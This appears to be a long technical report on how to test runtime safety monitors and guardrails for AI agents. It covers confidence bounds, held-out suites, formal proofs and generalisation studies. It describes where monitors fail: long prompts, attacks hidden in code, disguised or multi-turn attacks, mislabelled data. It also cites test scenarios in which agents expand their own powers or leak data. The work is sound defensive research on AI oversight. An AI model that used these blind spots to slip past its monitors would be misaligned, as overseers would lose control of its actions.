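The share u is hard to measure. One way to estimate it is to collect real attacks from a source that had no influence on the suite and check whether each belongs to a kind that the suite covers. If all 59 attacks in such a sample do, the zero-miss rule puts u below 5% at 95% confidence. With b = 1%, the overall bound is then 5.95%, but confidence may be as low as 90% because either of the two bounds could be wrong. Incident records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which are probably the most likely to be of an unfamiliar kind.

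### Tuning the monitor on the test suite

If a developer lowers a learned monitor's threshold until it catches all 50 dangerous scenarios in the suite, the measured miss rate is zero by construction. A new dangerous scenario from the same source would still have, on average, a 1 in 51 chance of scoring below the threshold, because its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51. The zero-miss bound for 50 scenarios, 5.8%, still holds after this one adjustment, but not after a search over many versions of the monitor.

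Suppose a developer tries twenty wordings of a monitor's prompt on the same 50 scenarios and keeps the one that misses the fewest. If all twenty have a true miss rate of 10% and their misses are independent, there is about an even chance that the chosen wording will miss at most one scenario, for a measured miss rate of 2% or less. In practice, different wordings tend to miss many of the same scenarios, which makes the effect smaller. But a developer who reads each missed scenario and adds a line about it to the prompt can reach a perfect score while barely improving the monitor on other attacks.

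A held-out test corrects this. The developer finalizes the prompt, threshold and model version before running the monitor on fresh scenarios. With a true miss rate of 10%, the winning prompt would miss five of 50 fresh scenarios on average. The binomial formula applies again because the monitor was not selected based on its results on these scenarios.

The fresh scenarios should also come from templates that were not used in tuning. If the developer tunes the monitor on ten variants of an attack and holds out ten more for the test, they have already seen most of what the second ten could reveal.

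A held-out suite loses this value as soon as the developer uses its results to change the monitor. Testing then has to start again on new scenarios, as it does after a repair, even if the developer changed only one word of the prompt.

A stricter test can partly compensate for a shortage of fresh scenarios. If the developer fixes all twenty prompts in advance and wants 95% confidence in the bound for whichever one is selected, each prompt's bound needs 99.75% confidence. Claiming a failure rate below 1% then takes 597 scenarios with no failures, about twice the usual 299. This correction doesn't work if the developer writes later prompts in response to earlier results.

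### The dispute over statistical testing of software

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that these formulas don't apply to most software because they assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. One of their examples is a program with a counter that can hold numbers only up to 65,535. It works 65,535 times in a row and then fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. Another program, which can't handle 29 February, would run without failure for 35,040 hours, from March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and then fail the next day. They also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is no evidence that one copy will run for two hours.

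Monitors can have the same problems. For example, a monitor that keeps a running total of payments has a memory. A monitor that reads an agent's whole history may do well on short sessions and badly on long ones, and running more short sessions won't reveal this.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that these examples show people misusing the method. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the tester must sample from all the dates on which it will run, and leaving some out is "a textbook mistake". They accept that the simple model doesn't always fit, but say that more general models exist for such cases and that guidance on software with memory dates back at least to their own 1997 work. They also cite the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The requirement was no more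 than one failure per 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, adds that Daniels and Tudor never define what counts as one trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input and an outcome. If the tester resets the program's memory before each trial, the counter can't carry over and the objection no longer applies. For the payments monitor, one scenario would have to be a whole day of payments, starting from a total of zero.

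Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin less than the tone of their exchange suggests. They allow that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock with no memory. Ladkin agrees with them that nobody should copy a number of tests from an industry standard without checking that its conditions apply. They mainly disagree about how often real software meets those conditions. Daniels and Tudor prefer mathematical proof wherever practicable, with testing as support. That may work for a monitor made of fixed rules, but the developer of a learned monitor has little choice except to test it and defend the assumptions.

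Salako and Zhao offer a way to test without taking independence for granted. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they add one quantity to the usual model, the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. For a system with failure rate p, the chance of n clean tests becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

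If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the chance of a clean record, meaning no failures in n tests, is (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, all the tests give the same result and the chance of a clean record is 1 − p, however many tests there are. A system that fails on 10% of demands would then have a 90% chance of passing a million tests. In practice, such a record could come from tests that are all easy, or from scoring that doesn't register failures.

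Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, but the assessor also states how likely positive correlation between test results is. In three examples where the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 5%, the guaranteed confidence rises as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because even a system with a tiny failure rate would be expected to fail eventually, so after enough clean tests it becomes more plausible that the tests cannot reveal a failure.

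Their follow-up on possibly correlated tests gives an example with 100,000 clean tests of a system that can't be entirely free of faults. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 0.0047%. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the bound rises to 10%. Salako and Zhao show that confidence need not fall this sharply if the system might be perfect, but they don't think self-driving software can be, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same is true of a learned monitor.

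These are worst cases, so they give little indication of how large the correlation usually is. The model also links each test only to the one before it, whereas scenarios from one template resemble each other in any order. The exact figures therefore shouldn't be applied to a monitor's test suite. But they do support the critics' point that a long record without failures can't by itself establish that the tests were informative.

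A few isolated failures can help build confidence in the monitor, because they rule out the possibility that every test gives the same result. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although this may take many more successful tests. If a monitor has missed nothing, testers can partly check whether the tests would always give the same result by running the suite with the monitor switched off. Every dangerous scenario should then register as a miss, and any that doesn't has a wrong label or a scoring fault.

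## What small scenario suites have shown

Several recent evaluations of runtime safety monitors used fewer than forty scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, tested a runtime that stands between an agent and the files, programs and services it uses. Before each operation, the runtime checks that the agent has permission and that the data may go where the agent wants to send it. In some of the main suite's 33 tasks, the agent tries to expand its own powers, for example by registering new tools or starting child processes. All 33 ended safely. The runtime refused none of the 119 permitted attempts, and none of the 119 effects that took place was unauthorised.

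Those actions came from scripted plans, not a language model, so the tasks test the runtime's checks but not how a model would behave. Zhang also gave a real model four workflows, such as issuing a refund through a customer portal, and ran each three times. All twelve runs were safe. Three more scenarios passed with real tool calls to a local test service, as did 80 that only model the effects and never call a tool. Pooling all 128 clean results would give an upper bound of 2.3%, but they come from four different kinds of test. Zhang reports them separately and writes that the main figures "do not estimate open-world agent risk".

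The figure of 0 out of 119 counts only effects that took place. It leaves out attacks that the runtime blocked, so it also isn't a miss rate. Zhang's comparison with a plain tool wrapper better shows how many tasks were dangerous. With the wrapper, 20 of the 33 tasks failed the safety check. The other 13 ended safely with hardly any protection, so about 20 tasks could have revealed a miss.

Wang and colleagues tested their AgentSpec rules for autonomous vehicles on eight scenarios, in which the vehicle breaks a traffic law, crashes or gets stuck. Hand-written rules prevented the problem in every run of all eight. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote without seeing any example scenarios worked in five. Two of the three failures were at traffic lights, where the generated rule didn't specify the right behaviour. In the third, the vehicle was supposed to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the generated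 rule limited its speed only in the fast lane.

In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) combined two monitors for an agent that responds to computer incidents. One checks the order of events, such as whether someone approved a repair recently enough. The other reads outgoing reports and checks where they are going. Seven scripted sequences produced 34 requests, of which six were unsafe. Together, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones.

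In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for an agent that plans military medical evacuations. The monitor stopped all nine attacks and let all nine harmless sequences through. A second suite, about supply convoys, gave identical results. However, the researchers had built each convoy scenario as a counterpart to a medical one, and they note that the second suite "does not double the sample".

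The table gives the limits these counts would support if the cases were independent draws from real use. The limits are upper bounds at 95% confidence, except for the driving rules, which have a two-sided 95% interval.

| Evaluation | Result | Limit under that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, scripted tasks | 33 of 33 safe | up to 8.7% of tasks unsafe |
| Zhang, runs with a real model | 12 of 12 safe | up to 22% of runs unsafe |
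| Wang and colleagues, generated driving rules | 5 of 8 scenarios handled | success rate between 24.5% and 91.5% |
| Ferrando, both monitors | 0 of 6 unsafe requests let through | miss rate up to 39% |
| Kekatos and colleagues, medical suite | 0 of 9 attacks let through | miss rate up to 28% |

### Why these cases are not draws from real use

None of these suites meets the assumption. Ferrando chose the six unsafe requests so that each monitor alone would miss some of them. This is a sensible way to test whether the monitors complement each other, but it doesn't measure how often an agent in use would make each kind of request. The driving scenarios come from a collection of known violations. The monitor's miss rate in real use could therefore be higher than the limit in the table, even with a larger suite.

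The cases aren't independent either. Both traffic-light scenarios test the same law, so one bad rule caused two of the three failures. If we count requirements instead of scenarios, the generated rules handled four out of six, and the interval widens to between 22% and 96%. Zhang's twelve runs with a real model cover only four workflows. Counting each workflow once raises the upper bound from 22% to 53%.

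A suite may also omit harmless cases. All eight driving scenarios are dangerous, so they can't measure false alarms. The generated rule against collisions passed both of its scenarios by making the vehicle stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. Wang and colleagues' own rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking instead. Both rules have the same pass rate, which doesn't reflect the difference passengers would notice.

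### What a small suite can establish

One success is enough to show that a mechanism can work. Ferrando ran an incident-response agent four times with a small language model choosing the actions. In one run the agent finished its work safely, and in the other three the monitor blocked an unsafe step. These runs, which Ferrando calls "single witnesses", show that the model's choices reach the monitor and that a blocked action has no effect, but not how often the model would choose an unsafe action.

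In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) make a similarly limited claim for their permission system, which they illustrate with three case studies but do not benchmark. In one, an agent drafts replies to customers but can send them only if the operator's policy allows it.

A small suite can also show that a developer has fixed a known failure, as one did for the hand-written driving rules in eight specific situations. Taken as evidence about driving in general, the same result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

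Small suites are particularly good for comparing two versions of a monitor. If a tester removes one component and reruns the same scripted scenarios, any new failure must come from the removal. All six unsafe requests went through when neither of Ferrando's two monitors was running, and two went through when either one ran alone. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor checks locations, the order of events and the meaning of text. Each type of check alone let seven of the nine attacks through, and the best pair let three through.

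A comparison that finds no difference is harder to interpret. When Zhang removed the barrier between different agents' data, two unauthorised effects occurred. Removing the limit on what child processes inherit allowed one, and removing the approval check on individual operations allowed none. The other checks may make the approval check redundant, or the 33 tasks may not include an attack that only the approval check would stop. To find out, Zhang would need a task designed to get past the other checks.

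### Fixed rules and proof

The case for few scenarios is strongest when a monitor applies a fixed rule to an action that it observes completely. For example, a gate might allow payments only to recipients on an approved list. An attacker may have many ways to persuade the agent to send money, but the gate checks only whether the recipient's name is on the list, so a tester who samples a thousand of those attacks will mostly repeat the same test.

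The tester can instead work from the code and aim for branch coverage, where the tests together produce every outcome of every decision in the program. In Jin and colleagues' system, the function that decides on a request can end in seven places, and seven well-chosen requests can reach them all. The function first denies anything on a list of forbidden operations, then denies changes if the agent is in read-only mode, then goes through three sets of rules, and finally either asks the user or allows the request.

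Branch coverage can still miss a mistake within a branch, such as a time limit that is off by one. Ferrando's rule requires an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. To test the program that enforces it, Ferrando defined six kinds of event and generated every possible sequence of up to four:

6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ = 1,554 sequences

A second, independently written program gave the same verdict at every step of every sequence, 5,910 verdicts in all. Four events are too few to reach the six-step limit, so Ferrando tested another 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages on both sides of the limits. The test covered every short sequence, so the results for those sequences have no sampling error.

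Proof can extend the result to sequences of any length. Ferrando's argument needs four conditions:

- Every effect has to pass through the gate.
- The gate handles requests one at a time and knows which effects have really happened.
- It rejects every request that would make the history unsafe.
- A rejected request, or a failure of the monitor, never leads to an effect.

The history is safe before the agent has done anything. If the gate blocks a request, the history doesn't change, and the gate releases a request only if the history would still be safe afterward. This is true of every request, so the history stays safe however long the agent runs.

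*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that run commands on a computer. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Suppose an agent may upload a public report but not a company's inventory. Tether allows it to upload the report. If the agent then overwrites the report file with the inventory and runs the same upload command, Tether blocks the upload because the label "sensitive" moved with the copied data. The label would follow the data through any number of temporary files, so testers don't need separate scenarios for two, three or ten copies to establish that the rule works.

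*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate with a proof that its decisions match the formal meaning of its policy. On the agent benchmark τ²-bench, unguarded agents made at least 33 tool calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. The proof makes zero the expected result, but the test is still worth running because it can reveal a mistake in how the developers connected the gate to the agent.

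### Where the proof stops

A proof can show that a monitor enforces its rule, but the rule may not cover every danger. A monitor could enforce o1's fog rule perfectly and still let the car speed in the slow lane. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in rules that o1 wrote for coding agents. A rule against deleting critical configuration files sometimes covered only the files in o1's examples. Branch coverage wouldn't reveal the problem, because a missing condition has no branch to test.

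A monitor can also translate real events into the rule's terms incorrectly. Tether's rules refer to copying and uploading, but a computer carries out a command as a series of low-level requests to the operating system. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records those requests and infers what the command did. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this, as a precaution, as passing information between them, which can cause false alarms.

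Sistla and colleagues' guarantees hold only if this translation is correct. They check it by fuzzing, which means running many automatically generated inputs in search of errors, so the guarantees still depend on testing. On two benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack in which it could trace all the actions, with false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. They exclude from this result attacks that work through databases or background programs, which Tether can only block wholesale, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of information.

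Ferrando deliberately introduced two translation errors. In the first test, a report contained a secret, but its label marked it as harmless. The event monitor receives only the label, not the report's text, so it let the report through even though its rule against sending secrets was correct. In the second, Ferrando removed the label that identifies which incident an event belongs to, and an approval for one incident then authorised a report about a different one.

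Kekatos and colleagues found an error in their monitor by accident. The monitor looked up a partner's authorisation under the partner's own name when the agent sent a record directly, but under the name of the partner's network zone when the agent opened a data channel. Legitimate requests to open a channel therefore failed, and in a later generated test the monitor refused all 33. The hand-written suite couldn't expose the error because its attack had no authorisation under either name, so blocking it was correct whichever name the monitor used.

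*Agenra* (2026) presents a partly verified authorisation system for agents and states what its proofs leave out. Among other things, they do not cover the decoding of requests, the declarations of what each tool does, the judgements of content scanners or any hidden effects. Some of the proofs also apply to companion models of the system rather than to the code that runs.

When a proved rule relies on a learned classifier, the developer still has to test the classifier on enough scenarios to bound its miss rate. If the classifier misses 5% of the emails that contain personal data, the rule lets those emails through, even though its proof remains valid. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent scenarios with no misses.

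## What tests on unfamiliar data and in other domains have found

A clean result on scenarios from one source doesn't apply to scenarios from other sources, so testers have to measure separately how much worse a monitor does on those. Several studies have done this for learned monitors, and the drop in performance is often many times larger than the error bar on the original score.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

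Developers often train a monitor on a pool of public datasets and test it by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts together, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. In each round, no prompt is in both the training and test data, but prompts from every dataset are in both, so the monitor is never tested on an unfamiliar source.

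Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds back a whole source at a time:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the monitor on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Start again with a different dataset, until each has been the test once.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used both methods on the same kind of classifier, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations. The data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful content, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 for the held-out tests.

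Fomin's main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One AUC point is 0.01. Because AUC isn't calculated at a particular threshold, it doesn't show how many attacks a monitor would miss at the threshold its operator uses.

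With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means it ranked a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one in about one in 250 pairs from familiar sources and one in 11 from unfamiliar ones. Across four language models, cross-validation overstated performance on unfamiliar sources by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

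An ordinary held-out test didn't reveal the problem. Six of the datasets come with official test prompts, which Fomin kept out of training, and the Llama probe's AUC on these prompts was 0.997. So a developer can test on new scenarios, as the earlier section on tuning recommends, and still get a badly inflated result if those scenarios come from the same sources as the training data.

The drop in accuracy also varied a great deal between datasets. When Fomin held out an entire dataset, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on one and 1.2 points on another. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe missed 1.1% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset about agents that use tools, and 57.2% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset. A probe built with the same method on a small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

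These results evaluate a way of building monitors. A developer would normally deploy a monitor trained on all 17 datasets, which leaves no unfamiliar dataset to test it on. Fomin points out that holding back one dataset can also understate the drop when the datasets share a methodology, because the one held back is then not very unfamiliar. This method also doesn't test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

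### Recognising the dataset

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label every prompt in it correctly without detecting attacks. For example, the Enron emails are all harmless, so a classifier can label them correctly from their email formatting alone.

Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the Llama model's activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

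To find out whether the malicious-prompt classifier relied on such clues, Fomin retrained it without each dataset in turn and compared the weight it gave each feature:

retention = the lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.2, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in each classifier, 14 had a retention below 0.5 in the Llama classifier and 22 did in a Gemma classifier.

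This is good evidence that the classifiers learned clues specific to particular datasets, but weaker evidence that those clues explain the drop. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. The drop was also large, at 12.5 points, on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset isn't enough to tell whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the clues cause the drop.

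The problem is also hard to remove through training. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, average performance on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points. Performance rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, which suggests that some signals identify both datasets and attacks. The best of seven standard remedies improved performance by 0.7 points.

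### New prompts and harder prompts

Fomin trained the classifiers and so could control what was in their training data. Someone testing a published monitor usually can't, and the developer may have trained it on the prompts used in the test. One way to avoid this is to write new prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published guardrail models (classifiers that screen prompts or responses) on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

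Some of the drop could come from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a monitor that never flagged a prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of accuracy on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard correctly flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix explains little of its drop. Granite correctly flagged roughly half the harmful prompts in both sets.

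Young suggests that contamination may be responsible, meaning that the training data included public test prompts. But the public prompts also tended to state their harmful purpose openly, while the new ones only implied it, so the new ones might well be harder even for a monitor trained on neither set. Because the new prompts differed in both novelty and difficulty, the study can't show how much each contributed. Young acknowledges that it can't prove contamination.

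A better test would add new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those about as often as it caught the public prompts, memorisation could hardly explain the fall. If it missed far more of them, contamination or overfitting to the public collections would become much more likely.

Young also argues that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and recommends models with a small drop for use against new attacks. That advice is risky, because a monitor that performs equally badly everywhere has no drop. The two models with the smallest drops also had the lowest accuracy on harmless prompts, at about 65%. Of the new prompts, 93% were harmful and only ten were harmless, so a monitor that flags too readily does well on them, and one that flagged everything would beat all ten models. Even a monitor that let all ten harmless prompts pass could have a false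 alarm rate as high as 26%, so there are too few harmless prompts to tell which models flag too much.

In 11.1% of cases, Granite also answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of returning a verdict, a fault that its accuracy score doesn't show. An operator has to decide in advance what the system should do when Granite returns no verdict.

### From short inputs to long ones

The change between the two tests is clearer in Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini. As the first section described, one of their designs, an attention probe, missed far more attacks when the harmful request was in a long prompt full of code. These prompts were about a million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The attention probe missed 87.88% of the attacks in them, and a simpler probe, which averages its scores over every token, missed 99.13%.

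Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the scores of a few suspicious tokens. Suppose ten tokens are suspicious and each scores 100 points more than the others. They raise the average by one point in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only a thousandth of a point in a prompt of a million, which is too little for any useful threshold to detect.

One of the two remedies Kramár and colleagues found was to train the attention probe on long prompts. This reduced its miss rate on them to 1.34%, with a false alarm rate of 1.17%, but made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations for such long prompts don't all fit in the chips' memory.

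The remedy that required fewer resources was a new design that averages scores within each group of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average. Ten suspicious tokens in a row produce the same high score however long the prompt is. A probe of this design, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the design after comparing results on the test data, so these error rates may be slightly too low.

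Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. Some other designs that take a maximum, including the one described earlier with a false alarm rate of 82.14%, flagged a large share of harmless long prompts.

The new design fixed the problem with length, but the chosen probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had disguised. Language models used as monitors also missed long attacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash missing 6.06% and the smaller Flash Lite missing 55.41%. No method was best on every kind of test data, so a tester can't assume that the best monitor on one kind of unfamiliar data will also be the best on another.

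### Misses in one domain and false alarms in another

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt injection detectors in four specialised domains, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each. They trained one detector from DistilBERT, a small language model, and another that uses only how often words and word pairs occur.

| Domain | DistilBERT: misses | DistilBERT: false alarms | Word counts: misses | Word counts: false alarms |
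|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT made almost no errors on medical and financial texts, but it missed more than half the attacks in code and flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts. A developer who tested it only on medical and financial texts would not have found these failures. A single score for all four domains also hides them. DistilBERT's overall F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was a respectable 0.889.

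All the harmless legal texts came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, so the false alarms in the table may reflect that court's style rather than legal texts in general. A language model wrote all the attacks. DistilBERT's 25.4% is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 19.8 points, so two detectors built the same way could behave very differently on these texts.

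Shire and Kim also collected 872 harmless prompts from public sources that touch on subjects such as security or system instructions. Their best detector, built on a larger model called DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test, but 31.4% of the 872. Because they chose the 872 prompts to be difficult, the higher figure doesn't predict the false alarm rate in ordinary use, but it is a concern for operators whose users work in computer security.

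Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on all three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts. The lowest average false alarm rate among the three detectors was 22.6%.

They then gave the detectors extra training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on harmless test prompts written for the benchmark, but many false alarms remained on the public prompts. If they had tested only on the prompts written for the benchmark, they would have concluded that the extra training worked.

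### Attempts to improve transfer

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a monitor that copes better with data in unfamiliar formats. A plan to leak private data can appear as a user's request, a step in an agent's log or a message between two agents, and a monitor trained on one format often misses it in another. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, then trained a small guardrail to represent the versions of each case in similar ways.

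They tested it on three benchmarks whose formats or rules it had not been trained on. ATBench consists of logs of agents at work. In the other two, the task is to judge whether a behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the case. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Original guardrail | Ordinary training on the rewritten cases | Full UniGuard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
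| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 |

The average gain is 45.1 points. Ordinary training on the rewritten cases accounted for 32.1 of them because the examples were more varied, and the new training method added the other 13.0.

A poor monitor can still have an F1 in the sixties. If half the cases in a benchmark are dangerous, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. An operator would need UniGuard's miss rate and false alarm rate separately to know whether it is usable. Pham and colleagues claim that the guardrail works on new formats, but they don't claim that it works in entirely new domains or with new tools.

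David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried a much smaller change. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the model's answer to the user. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 with a Gemma model and 0.6 with a Qwen model whose AUC was already close to the maximum.

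The wording of the categories hardly affected the ranking. Asking Llama to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either, gained 3.6 points. The improvement seems to come from the request to classify, although David and Fomin caught more attacks by naming the real categories when they set a strict limit on false alarms.

They don't claim to have closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Fomin had earlier measured a gap of 8.4 points for the same Llama model on a different mix of datasets, so a gain of 3.8 points would probably leave much of it. The AUC rose in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, but these cover only nine datasets. If the method suits a dataset, it may well help all three models on it, so 22 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it seems that the method would help on a tenth dataset.

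### Counting domains

For a claim about new domains, the sample size is the number of domains tested. Suppose a tester draws k domains at random from all those where a monitor might be used, sets a standard for passing, and finds that the monitor passes in every one. The zero-miss formula then applies to domains instead of scenarios, and the share of all domains where the monitor could still fail has, at 95% confidence,

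upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Domains tested, all passed | Share of domains that could still fail, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Testing more scenarios per domain makes each pass more reliable but doesn't change the figures in this table. Suppose a monitor passes a domain if it catches all 59 dangerous scenarios tested there, which supports a miss rate below 5% in that domain. Testing 29 domains then takes 29 × 59 = 1,711 scenarios. If the monitor passes in every domain, the tester can claim that its miss rate is 5% or more in at most about 10.5% of domains. This figure is slightly above 10% because the monitor could pass by luck up to 5% of the time in a domain where its miss rate is that high. Using all 1,711 scenarios in a single domain would support a miss rate below 0.2% there, but would provide almost no evidence about other domains.

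As with a single suite, many good monitors would fail a test that allows no misses, so a realistic plan would allow a few misses in each domain and use more scenarios to compensate.

Fomin's 105,000 prompts came from only 17 datasets, so they provide little evidence about how accurate the Llama probe would be on new sources. In the leave-one-dataset-out tests, its accuracy was below 90% on 10 of the 17 datasets. If those datasets were a random sample, the two-sided 95% interval for the share of all such datasets where accuracy would fall below 90% would run from 33% to 82%.

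An older example is a model that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supplied by Epic, a medical records software company. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. A common rule for such studies is to include at least 100 events, in this case patients who develop sepsis, and Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2016) recommend 200 or more where possible. The Michigan study had 2,552, which is plenty for a precise estimate at Michigan Medicine, but it covered only one hospital system.

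Even the percentages in the table are optimistic, because the domains used in real tests aren't chosen at random. Nobody has a complete list of domains. Researchers use those with public data, which tends to exclude places with private records, such as banks and hospitals. Developers often start with the domains where they expect the monitor to work. Some domains are also so similar that passing in two of them adds little evidence beyond passing in one.

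A developer who knows where the monitor will be used can avoid much of this problem. If it will be used only in customer service, accounting and software development, the developer can test all three thoroughly and claim nothing about other domains. The remaining uncertainty is then mostly about how well the scenarios in each domain match real use. Before an operator uses the monitor in a fourth domain, such as medical records, it needs a new test there.

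## What large generated suites and simulation add

A new domain can require hundreds of dangerous scenarios, and few developers can write that many by hand. Language models can write them quickly, and a simulator can run them without putting anyone at risk. This makes suites of a thousand or more scenarios practical and lets the tester choose which dangers they cover. But the scenarios still aren't a sample of real use, and automation adds its own errors.

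### Building a large suite

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 1,000 agent trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, with an average length of nine turns. In one of them, a hidden instruction leads an agent to post a summary on Discord without verifying it.

The suite starts from a taxonomy of 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm. A program picks a category from each list and some tools from a pool of 2,084. A language model then outlines a task, decides where the danger will appear, and writes the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' replies and the agent's responses. In some trajectories, the agent obtains a permission early on and misuses it several turns later.

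The same outline also produces a safe version, in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. A monitor that reacts only to the topic will give both versions the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

Next, a program rejects trajectories that call non-existent tools or leave out required arguments, and a language model checks whether the rest are plausible and match their labels. Finally, five graduate students from the research team checked all 1,000 trajectories, with two reviewing each one and a third settling disagreements. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five trajectories and at least one risk category on 129.

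### How monitors did on ATBench

The false alarm rates in this table follow from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 12.9% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 29.0% | 18% |
| AgentDoG, a small model trained on agent trajectories | 11.1% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.6% | 0.6% |

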